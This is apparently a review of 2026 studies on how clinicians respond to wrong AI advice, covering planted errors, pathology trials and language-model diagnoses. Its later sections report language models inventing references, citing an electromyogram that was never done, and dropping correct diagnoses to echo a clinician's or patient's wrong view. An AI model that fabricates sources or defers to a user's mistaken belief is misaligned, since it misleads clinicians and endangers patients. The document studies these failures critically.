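| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51 | 50 |
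| Drug is useless | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug is useless | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the participants' choices made the labels look accurate. Because they treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. To notice that the labels were wrong, a doctor had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often. The labels also led the average participant to leave about ten more of the invented patients untreated in the low-sensitivity group than in the other, and about five of those ten would have recovered with the drug.

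A lack of data partly explains the high ratings. Participants treated 89% of the highly sensitive patients, so a participant saw only about three untreated ones for comparison. But in the second experiment, the average participant treated 11 patients labelled as having low sensitivity and left 19 untreated. That was enough data to suggest that the drug made little difference, yet participants still gave it an average rating of 47.

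In the first experiment, neither the participants' attitudes to AI nor their beliefs about this AI's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug, so choosing doctors who are sceptical of AI may offer little protection. In the data-labelling experiment described earlier, however, people with a more favourable view of AI corrected fewer errors.

It is also unclear whether it mattered that the labels were attributed to an AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier run the same task with anonymous internet users, without saying the labels came from an AI, and found the same pattern. Neither of the 2026 experiments had a group that saw no labels, or labels from a colleague, so any classification that looks official may have the same effect. Participants also knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, so Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels could have been reasonable.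 They argue, fairly, that this doesn't excuse the ratings, because participants made those after seeing 60 outcomes.

### Two pathology studies with real AI errors

Two other studies published in 2026 found less harm. Both used working AI models and left their mistakes as they were.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. More than half of the experts had over 15 years of experience. They first made their estimates unassisted, then repeated them at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others. Some genetic tests work only if a sample has enough tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold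 for one such test.

In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, experts followed the AI across that threshold. This turned a right answer into a wrong one 38 times and a wrong answer into a right one 29 times, so by this measure following the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had the AI's help. With no time limit, their typical error was 11.7 percentage points with the AI and 13.6 without it. Both results can hold because most improvements in an estimate don't move it across the threshold.

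The 38 harmful changes make up 7% of the 560 assessments, similar to the rates that Goddard found for older decision aids. This percentage can't be compared directly with the mammogram results, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong without it. When the AI was wrong and the expert's first answer was right, experts must have changed their answer more than 7% of the time.

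Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring. In their statistical model of an expert's final estimate, the expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. So an expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically end up near 29%, crossing the threshold without accepting the AI's answer.

For half of the images, the experts had only ten seconds. Harmful changes were equally frequent with and without this limit, at 19 out of 280 in each condition. But with the limit, the wrong estimates were off by 28 percentage points instead of 19, and the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Time pressure seems to have made experts rely more on the AI without making harmful changes more frequent, though 38 cases are too few to be sure.

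The largest of these experiments is a trial of PulmoFoundation, an AI model that reads slides of lung tissue. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists judge 658 cases both with and without the model's prediction. The two rounds were four weeks apart, in random order. The questions included whether a tumour was malignant and which organ it had started in.

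The pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% without the model to 91.7% with it. Across 5,264 pairs of readings, the diagnosis was wrong without AI and right with it in 9.1% of pairs, and right without AI and wrong with it in 0.6%, or 32 pairs. In 20 of those 32 pairs the model's prediction was correct, so bad advice did not cause the error. People are not always consistent from one reading to the next, and some of the changes in Rosbach and colleagues' study may also have happened without any AI.

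The harm was small mainly because the model was seldom wrong. Its prediction was incorrect in 120 readings, or 2.3%, and in 93 of those the pathologist gave the same wrong answer. The published counts make it possible to separate the readings where the model was right from those where it was wrong:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of readings | 5,144 | 120 |
| Pathologist right without AI | 84.5% | 28.3% |
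| Pathologist right with AI | 93.3% | 21.7% |

Without AI, the pathologists were right in only 28% of their readings of the cases that the model got wrong, so these slides were evidently difficult for people too. There were therefore few correct answers for the model's wrong advice to change. Pathologists gave the model's wrong answer in 93 readings, but in 81 of these the same pathologist had also got the case wrong without AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without it. Each case had eight readers, so the right-hand column covers only 15 different cases.

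The model alone was right 97.7% of the time, compared with 91.7% for pathologists using it. They corrected 26 of its errors but replaced 344 of its correct predictions with wrong diagnoses. The trial is good evidence that the software helps pathologists, but it also shows that their review raises the model's error rate from 2.3% to 8.3%, at least when they have only the slide. In practice, they could often order another stain before deciding.

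The display may have made the pathologists' job harder than necessary because it left out the model's confidence score for each prediction. Without these scores, they couldn't tell where to look more carefully. When Guo and colleagues later used the scores to sort the cases into three groups, all 120 wrong predictions were in the lowest-confidence group, which held 37% of the readings.

### Why the results differ

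Much of the difference between these studies disappears when only the cases in which the AI was wrong are counted. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists were right in 20% to 46% of such cases, depending on experience. Schlicker and colleagues' participants were right in 58% of them in the last block, and the PulmoFoundation pathologists were right in 22%. The pathologists were therefore no better than most of the radiologists at resisting wrong outputs, but they saw far fewer of them. If the model had been wrong in 30% of readings, as in the mammogram test, and the pathologists had behaved the same way, its wrong outputs would have turned a right answer into a wrong one in 3% of all readings instead of 0.2%.

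The difficulty of the cases matters just as much. Experimenters can plant errors in cases that most clinicians would get right unassisted, whereas a real model's errors tend to fall on cases that are hard for everyone. In the PulmoFoundation trial, pathologists kept the right answer in 22 of the 34 readings where the model was wrong and they had been right without it.

These figures allow a rough calculation for a model that is wrong 30% of the time. If its errors fell on slides as hard as those 15 cases, the model would raise pathologists' accuracy from about 68% to 72%. If they fell on slides of ordinary difficulty, it would lower their accuracy from about 84.5% to 82%. The calculation assumes that pathologists don't change their habits when errors become common, and it depends heavily on a few cases. But it shows that two models with the same accuracy can have opposite effects on the accuracy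 of the people who use them.

Some of the variation comes from differences between the tasks. In the heart-sound experiment, rejecting the AI's wrong answer was enough to be right, but a radiologist who distrusts a BI-RADS rating still has to choose among several others. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues could use a patient's history and laboratory results, while the doctors in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had only a label and the outcomes.

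Clinicians' experience mattered in some experiments but not in others. It clearly helped in the mammogram experiment, and Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced experts relied less on the AI. In the PulmoFoundation trial, junior pathologists gained more from the software (12.5 percentage points) than senior ones (4.4), possibly because they had more mistakes to correct. But experience made no difference to Schlicker and colleagues' results. Perhaps experience helps most when clinicians can judge the image confidently on their own, and many doctors get little practice at judging recorded heart sounds.

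### What planted errors can measure

Planting errors gives good evidence of cause because researchers decide which cases get the wrong output and can therefore tell whether it changed the clinicians' answers. They can also randomly assign people to different versions of the same system. Jabbour and colleagues tested heatmaps this way, and Schlicker and colleagues tested cognitive forcing. These comparisons are useful even if the exact percentages would be different in a hospital.

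An experiment can't show whether a product does more good than harm if the experimenter chose the AI's error rate. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the AI was simulated and was wrong for 12 of the 40 test images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, praises the study's internal validity but warns against generalising its figures to practice.

It is harder to say whether planted errors make clinicians look better or worse at catching mistakes than they are. Some features of the experiments probably make them look worse. Participants may take less care because no patient's health is at stake, and they usually can't examine the patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague. In the heart-sound experiment, they also had false information about the system's accuracy.

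Other features probably make clinicians look better. Planted errors can be easier to recognise than real ones, if real models err mostly on cases that also mislead people. Planted errors are also usually much more frequent, so participants have more chances to become suspicious. An experiment lasts an hour or so, while a radiologist may use the same software for years and see it make very few mistakes. Schlicker and colleagues point out that real faults may be subtler than theirs or intermittent, and that tired, busy clinicians would find them harder to notice. These influences work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their sizes.

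Researchers could avoid the problem by waiting for real errors, but with accurate software this takes a very large number of cases. The PulmoFoundation trial needed 5,264 assisted readings to observe how pathologists responded to 15 wrong predictions. To observe responses to 200 wrong predictions, it would have needed nearly 9,000 cases, each with several readers. Studies will need even more cases as models improve, so researchers studying how clinicians handle rare mistakes will probably have to keep planting them.

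## Experiments with wrong advice from language models

Unlike the classifiers in those experiments, a language model usually gives reasons for its diagnosis. Its argument can contain one false statement and be otherwise sound, or the conclusion can fail to follow even though every statement is true. To detect these errors, a clinician may have to do the work that the model was meant to save.

### Three checks on a written answer

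*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides a clinician's check of a language model's answer into three parts. The source check covers whether the cited references exist and contain what the model attributes to them. The interpretation check covers whether the model interpreted those references correctly, including their limitations and the patients they excluded. The conclusion check covers whether the recommendation follows from all the evidence together and suits the patient.

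The simplest check is to look up the sources, but this can take longer than expected. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports that 27% of the references a GPT model gave for questions in neurocritical care, and 50% of those from Grok, matched no real publication. Many of these fake references had believable authors, journal titles and page numbers, so a reader could identify them only by searching a database.

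More accurate models don't necessarily cite sources more reliably. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that the later GPT-5 did at least as well as senior orthopaedic trainees on a 2024 exam, yet fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references, including some in correct answers with sound reasoning. A false reference is therefore weak evidence that the answer is wrong, and clinicians who keep finding false references in correct answers may stop treating them as a warning.

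Interpretation is harder to check because experts disagree about what counts as faithful. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, three experts judged whether summaries of prostate cancer papers were true to the originals. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human-written summaries are also an unreliable standard. The experts rated 62% of their content as faithful, compared with 89% for the models' scientific summaries, although the human summaries came from a different collection of papers.

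The conclusion check requires the clinician to weigh everything at once. Ashoo asks why anyone would use a model if checking it means reading the studies, weighing them and forming a conclusion independently. This objection applies more to a treatment recommendation that balances five imperfect studies, which no test will settle, than to an answer that is easy to check. If a model suggests a rare disease that a single blood test can confirm, the doctor only needs to order the test, which can be much less work than finding the diagnosis.

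The reasons a model gives may also have little to do with how it reached its answer. As Ashoo points out, the model generates the explanation too. A convincing explanation shows only that someone could argue for the diagnosis, which is often true of wrong diagnoses as well. Umerenkov and colleagues, as summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a model's diagnosis even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

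### Planted errors and trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) tested how physicians respond to wrong written advice. The study recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

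Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could choose to consult ordinary medical references and recommendations from GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Half of the physicians were offered error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these vignettes. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse as the day went on. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The planted advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It cited an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity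 in muscles, that the physicians had never received.

A source check would have exposed this error, because a physician only had to look for the test in a short written case. In a hospital, the same check could take much longer, because the record might run to hundreds of pages and a result missing from one part could be in another. The conclusion check should also have exposed the error, since ALS would not explain the antibodies.

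Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Secondary accounts of the trial quote different results because it used two measures. One was a diagnostic reasoning score, which gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The other was whether the participant's top diagnosis was right.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Advice with planted errors | Difference after adjustment |
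|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Bihorac quotes the first row and Ashoo quotes the second. The "14-point difference" in some accounts is the adjusted difference in reasoning scores, not the unadjusted gap in the second row, which is also about 14 points.

These averages cover all six vignettes, but only three had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered the share of correct top diagnoses by about 29 points in the affected cases, from about 90% to 62%. Only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the false advice was probably larger.

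Like the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the trial had no group without AI, so the benefit of correct advice may account for part of the gap.

The trial can't show that AI training made no difference to automation bias, as Ashoo also writes it did, because all the physicians took the course. It does show that they were still quite prone to error after 20 hours of training. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a prompt at the moment of decision could help physicians who had already had such training.

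### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a colleague does the same harm, so Qazi and colleagues' result may not be automation bias. If a specialist's letter would have misled a physician just as easily, the physician did rely too much on the suggestion, but not because it came from a machine.

Some evidence from other experiments supports this objection. Vinas and colleagues found that meaningless labels misled people in the same way whether or not the labels were attributed to an AI. In Ly and colleagues' study of emergency visits, a few words in a triage nurse's note seem to have changed which tests doctors ordered. But neither study involved a page of medical reasoning.

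The main argument that language models pose a distinct risk of automation bias is that they write fluently. A colleague who is unsure often sounds unsure, but a model can sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified tested the idea directly.

Researchers could settle the dispute by giving two groups of physicians the same false text, telling one group that an AI wrote it and the other that a colleague did, and giving a third group no advice. The experiment would also need correct versions of the text, because physicians might give extra weight to anything from an AI, right or wrong. If the false text misled physicians equally often whichever source they were given, "automation bias" would be the wrong term for what Qazi and colleagues observed. The trial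 would have to be larger than theirs, which had 22 physicians in each group and a margin of error of about eight points either way in its estimate for the top diagnosis. A trial of that size could easily miss a modest difference between the effects of advice from an AI and from a colleague.

Which remedy to try depends partly on whether physicians believe wrong advice from colleagues as readily as wrong advice from AI. If they do, warnings about AI would make little sense, while better habits of checking evidence would protect against both. But even if each wrong statement does the same harm, one model can repeat its mistake in hundreds of hospitals, whereas a colleague's mistake usually reaches a few patients.

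### How many false statements readers notice

Qazi and colleagues scored diagnoses, which don't reveal how many physicians noticed that something was wrong. Ashoo describes a study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, that tested whether junior clinicians in simulated encounters could identify hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. The clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians detected none.

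Suppose a page contains three hallucinations and a reader has a 15.8% chance of noticing each. The reader has about a 40% chance of noticing at least one, but less than a 1% chance of noticing all three. Real readers would probably do better, because finding the first would make them suspicious of the rest. Still, a clinician who corrects one false sentence and signs the note may well leave others in it.

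The clinicians detected no more hallucinations when the clinical stakes were higher. Clinicians could miss most errors and still prevent most of the harm if they caught the dangerous ones, but this study provides no evidence that they do. Ashoo rightly cautions that the results may not apply to experienced physicians.

Readers may accept a wrong answer even when they are somewhat suspicious of it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 people who said they were registered nurses and nine who said they were physicians. Each participant read 21 short cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation that GPT-4 had drafted. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, rated their trust in it, and then learned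 whether it was correct.

Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones, counting the few cases in which they ran out of time as rejections. Yet they rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than correct ones on a seven-point trust scale. Choudhury and colleagues point out that this is a pattern in averages, so it doesn't prove that individuals saw an error and accepted it anyway. Even so, a hospital whose staff report less trust in wrong advice can't conclude that they are rejecting it.

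Participants also had unusually good reasons to be suspicious, because the system was wrong more than half the time and they received feedback and points after every case. A lack of feedback therefore can't fully explain why people accept wrong advice. These participants may have done so partly because the task was too hard for them. Most were nurses, and Choudhury and colleagues designed the task to examine reliance on AI rather than to test whether participants could make the diagnosis themselves.

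By the formula from the theory section, reviewers who reject 50% of wrong recommendations and 16% of correct ones reduce errors only if the system is wrong more than about a quarter of the time, even if they correct every wrong recommendation they reject.

Wrong advice can also come in research summaries, which give the reader little to check. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial with 20 physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals. Each read four abstracts of medical research that GPT-5 had written in its "thinking" mode. Half contained accurate claims, and the rest contained deliberately false ones with plausible explanations.

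The physicians said they would act on 31 of 40 accurate abstracts (78%) and 23 of 40 false ones (58%). Yesil concludes that they fell for the false abstracts almost as often as they accepted the true ones, but a 20-point gap is noticeable. With only 80 ratings, though, the gap could be due to chance. A physician's decision to act raised the odds that an abstract was true by a factor of 1.35 (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.85), so the true factor could be 1, which would mean the physicians couldn't tell true abstracts from false ones.

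Physicians also gave accurate and false abstracts similar scores for accuracy, precision, structure and grammar. They gave higher scores for accuracy, precision and structure to the abstracts they would act on, which Yesil takes as evidence that persuasive writing drove their decisions. The reverse is equally possible, since people tend to rate claims they already believe as accurate.

These physicians judged whether a claim sounded right. They might have caught more of the false claims with the full paper and some time, so their 43% detection rate reflects how well they judge abstracts more than how well they check research. However, many busy doctors read only the abstract.

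### Misleading explanations and inexperienced readers

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration in novice medical students*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report that fluent reasons did not make right answers persuasive, even though we would expect them to if they make wrong answers persuasive. In their trial, 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. One group received no explanations, another correct AI explanations, and a third misleading ones. The misleading explanations were about as long as the correct ones and often used true premises to support a false conclusion.

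*Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (Solan, 2026) reports that students got 21% of the questions right without explanations, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. In the misleading group, 70% of wrong answers were the option the explanation had promoted, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. This means students chose the promoted wrong option in about 64% of all answers with a misleading explanation and about 20% without any.

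The result for correct explanations is hard to explain, because students would have scored well over 60% if they had followed them as readily as the misleading ones. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* that ready-made answers lead to shallower learning. That might explain why students would do badly later without help, but they don't need deep understanding to pick the option an explanation supports. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less clearly to one option. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the trial is good evidence that misleading explanations do harm, but not that correct ones are useless.

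A score of 21% is also roughly what guessing would produce on questions with five options. These students had little knowledge to help them tell good arguments from bad ones.

Correct and misleading explanations both raised students' average confidence, from 1.42 on a three-point scale without explanations to about 1.9. Students given correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Students given misleading ones were about equally confident either way, so they could no longer use their confidence to judge when to ask for help.

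Experienced physicians can resist wrong AI advice much better than laypeople. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises an experiment by Xu and colleagues, published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. These explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong, a larger drop than with any other version of the tool. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, and primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing reason for a wrong diagnosis.

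This is the best evidence so far that fluent explanations can mislead people, at least laypeople, more than the AI's answer alone does, but it also suggests that they don't mislead everyone. Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence. But physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, particularly if it came with an explanation. Their resistance seems to depend on having their own opinion to compare with the AI's.

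### When the sources are real

Developers often try to make answers easier to check by having the model search a collection of guidelines, textbooks or papers and show the passages it used. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, should prevent invented references, but the clinician still has to check the interpretation and the conclusion.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a language model's advice on 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Twenty of them had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians first gave their own answer, then saw the answer of an open model, Llama-4 Scout, with passages from guidelines and a textbook. After rating whether each passage supported the model's answer, they could change their own.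 Nobody told them that some of the model's answers were wrong.

Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts make it possible to split the 736 decisions by who was right at the start:

| Physician's first answer | Model's answer | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 (99%) |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 (65%) |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 (64%) |
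| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 (0%) |

The physicians gained because they faced the situation in the third row much more often than the one in the second. They found it about as hard to resist bad advice as to accept good advice. Chanda and colleagues argue that this isn't the blind deference people associate with automation bias, and the 65% in the second row supports their claim.

The model alone, however, was right in 87.5% of these decisions. The physicians corrected 31 of its 92 errors but ended up wrong in 67 cases where it had been right, usually because they didn't adopt its correct answer. The pair did well compared with physicians alone, but its error rate was 17.4%, against 12.5% for the model alone.

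Physicians have left good advice unused in other trials too. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. *AI Consilium* lists two later trials in which access to a model helped physicians, but physicians using the model still did not clearly outperform the model alone.

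In the last row of the table, where the physician and the model were both wrong, nobody found the right answer. Clinicians can make such cases more common by telling the model what they suspect. Bihorac describes a trial in which 70 US physicians worked through written cases with an AI that gave its opinion either before or after they gave theirs. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had been given them, and in 3% when it answered first. An AI's agreement is therefore weaker evidence for a diagnosis if the doctor has already told it what they suspect.

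Chanda and colleagues' most worrying result is that physicians gave up right answers more often when they thought the model's citations supported its wrong ones. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that none of the cited passages supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing that the model's answer is correct, and looking up the sources would not have helped because the passages came from real guidelines and a textbook.

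The result doesn't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is observational and rests on 48 decisions. To test the cause, researchers would have to randomly attach supporting, merely relevant and contradictory passages to right and wrong answers.

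When the model was right, the same physicians adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they saw citations supporting it and in 34% if they did not. Removing the citations might therefore help them keep some right answers but leave more of their wrong ones uncorrected.

### What carries over to newer models

Qazi and colleagues used GPT-4o, as did the study that found a detection rate of 15.8%. Choudhury and colleagues used GPT-4, Chanda and colleagues used Llama-4 Scout, and the experiment with fabricated abstracts used GPT-5. Stronger models than all of these are now available, so the experiments can't show how often a current model would give wrong advice.

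Findings about how people respond to false text should go out of date more slowly. When researchers chose or wrote the errors themselves, as Qazi and Teng did, the model's accuracy had little effect on the result. A physician who believes false text about a nonexistent electromyogram would presumably believe it whichever model produced it.

The kind of error may change as models improve. A careful reader can catch a crude mistake, such as an invented test result, by looking for it. If better models stop making crude mistakes, more of the remaining errors will be matters of interpretation or emphasis, and the detection rate could fall. Teng and colleagues' results give some support to this concern. On the questions with the most persuasive misleading explanations, 82% of students chose the promoted wrong answer, compared with 42% on the questions with less persuasive ones. But those students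 were beginners and the explanations were deliberately invented, so the gap may be smaller for physicians facing errors a model makes on its own.

A better model can help even if its errors are harder to spot. GPT-5 with the same search system answered 93% of questions correctly on the larger set from which Chanda and colleagues drew theirs. If the physicians had used it, the model's error rate would have fallen from 12.5% to 7%. But if they had corrected its wrong answers and overridden its correct ones at the same rates as before, their error rate with the model would have fallen only from 17.4% to about 14%. Most of the remaining errors would have come from physicians not adopting correct answers. They might well trust a better model more, which would prevent some of those errors but let more of the model's mistakes through.

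Exam questions also make the models look better than they are. On open-ended questions that Chanda and colleagues based on newly published case reports, GPT-5 with the search system was right only 80.5% of the time. *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* (Cheng, 2026) describes an evaluation by Rao and colleagues of 21 models on 29 vignettes. The models were good at the final diagnosis but poor at the early stage, when several diagnoses are still possible. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* notes that newer models did better. The researchers had also switched off web search and reasoning, so current systems should do better still. Any remaining weakness, however, would affect the early stage, when clinicians have the fewest test results to check an answer against.

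Most of the experiments also gave clinicians a finished case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models have used fixed written cases or structured tasks rather than a consultation in progress. The myasthenia gravis vignette included the antibody result. A doctor who reads "likely ALS" mid-consultation might never order the antibody test, and would then have nothing in the record to contradict the model.

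## What happens when the AI system is given wrong information

In most of the experiments described so far, the case information was accurate and only the AI system's output was wrong. A physician who reread the myasthenia gravis vignette could see that nobody had done an electromyogram. If the patient information is wrong, rereading it won't expose the error, because the AI system's output agrees with it.

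An output based on wrong information can also be mistaken for a second opinion. Suppose a doctor wrongly suspects pneumonia, mentions this to a language model and gets back a list of diagnoses with pneumonia at the top. The doctor may take the list as independent support for pneumonia, but it isn't if the model would have repeated whatever the doctor suspected. The wrong information can come from the clinician, the patient, the record or a poor image, and researchers have mostly tested these sources separately.

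### What the clinician tells the model

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much a clinician's reasoning changes a model's answer. They used 61 difficult real cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Case Records and tested eight models in 21 configurations, some of which allowed more reasoning before the answer. Each model first read the case alone and listed possible diagnoses and next steps. It then read the same case with a clinician's list attached and was told to do its own analysis. The researchers ran every case 20 times.

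In one condition, the attached list came from an expert and included the right diagnosis. The model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's in 65.8% of runs without the attached list and 93.5% with it. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. In a smaller analysis of GPT-4o, based on a dataset of exchanges between clinicians and an AI, the figure for diagnoses rose much more, from 8.3% to 79.4%.

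Lopez and colleagues call this "content steering" and distinguish it from flattery, in which the model's output states that the doctor is right. Content steering is harder to notice because the output presents the doctor's ideas as the result of the model's own analysis.

In the other condition, the clinician's list left out the right diagnosis and included next steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest. This lowered the share of runs in which the model included the right diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points, whereas the expert's list had raised it by 20.4 points.

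These averages overstate the benefit of sharing one's reasoning with a model. The expert's list already contained the right diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying, and a clinician who has thought of the right diagnosis has less need to hear it again. A model is most useful to a clinician who has missed the diagnosis, but in that case the clinician's list makes the model less accurate. Even then, the models kept much of their usefulness. GPT-5 without added reasoning named the right diagnosis in 75.5% of runs by itself and 65.1% after the misleading list, a loss of about one in seven of its correct suggestions. A clinician who had missed the diagnosis would still have found it somewhere in the model's answer about two times in three.

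The effect of the misleading list varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B lost 17.2. GPT-5 lost between 1.7 and 4.4 points when it reasoned for longer, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. More reasoning made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lost a few points at every setting.

The models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians had graded each misleading next step by the harm it could do. On average, 41% of the steps that could cause severe harm, and 32% of those that could cause death, appeared in at least one of a model's 20 runs. Only 9.7% and 5.3%, respectively, appeared in more than half of the runs. A doctor who asks once would therefore see such a step less often than the 41% and 32% figures suggest. The figures for individual models imply that only 27 steps were graded as potentially fatal, so the percentages for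 that group are rough.

Doctors also argue with models. In another test, Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue for the right diagnosis when the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had chosen the right one.

| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.6% |
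| GPT-5 without added reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with added reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

If GPT-4o changes its answer after a clinician argues with it, the clinician learns almost nothing about who was right, because the model would very likely have switched whether the argument was correct or not. GPT-5 with added reasoning was about four times as likely to switch when the clinician was right as when the clinician was wrong, so a switch is evidence that the clinician is right. But it also kept its original answer after nearly three-quarters of the correct arguments. A clinician can't tell from the wording of a reply which kind of model wrote it.

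Clinicians have no safe way to phrase a wrong suggestion, because supporting reasons can affect models differently. Without added reasoning, GPT-5 gave up a correct diagnosis more often when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one (46%) than when the clinician only asserted it (17%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct diagnosis less often with reasons (43%) than without (74%).

When the researchers added a sentence in which the clinician admitted to not being confident, three models recovered most or all of the correct diagnoses they had lost because of the misleading list, and they kept the benefit of the expert's list. A doctor who is wrong but certain won't type that sentence, though software could add it automatically. In GPT-5, this and similar prompts also did not reliably reduce the share of potentially fatal steps that appeared at least once.

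*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, describes doctors who form their own view first and then use a language model as a second opinion. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." That is sensible, but the doctor's opinion can also influence the AI. In the trial with 70 US physicians described in the previous section, the AI repeated all three of a physician's diagnoses far more often when it had already been given them.

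### What the patient believes

Patients often arrive with a theory about what is wrong. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated this with 1,273 multiple-choice cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A language model, GPT-4o Mini, played the patient and, in the neutral version, described the case accurately. In the biased version, the simulated patient had settled on a wrong answer, which the researchers had selected as the most plausible of the three wrong options. It emphasised whatever fitted that answer and played down the rest, but left no facts out. After three rounds of conversation, the model under test picked one of the four options.

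The biased patient lowered the accuracy of the six main models by 7 to 39 points. The researchers then had each of the six talk to the patient and a seventh model, o1-mini, read the transcript and decide. OpenAI built o1-mini to reason at length before answering.

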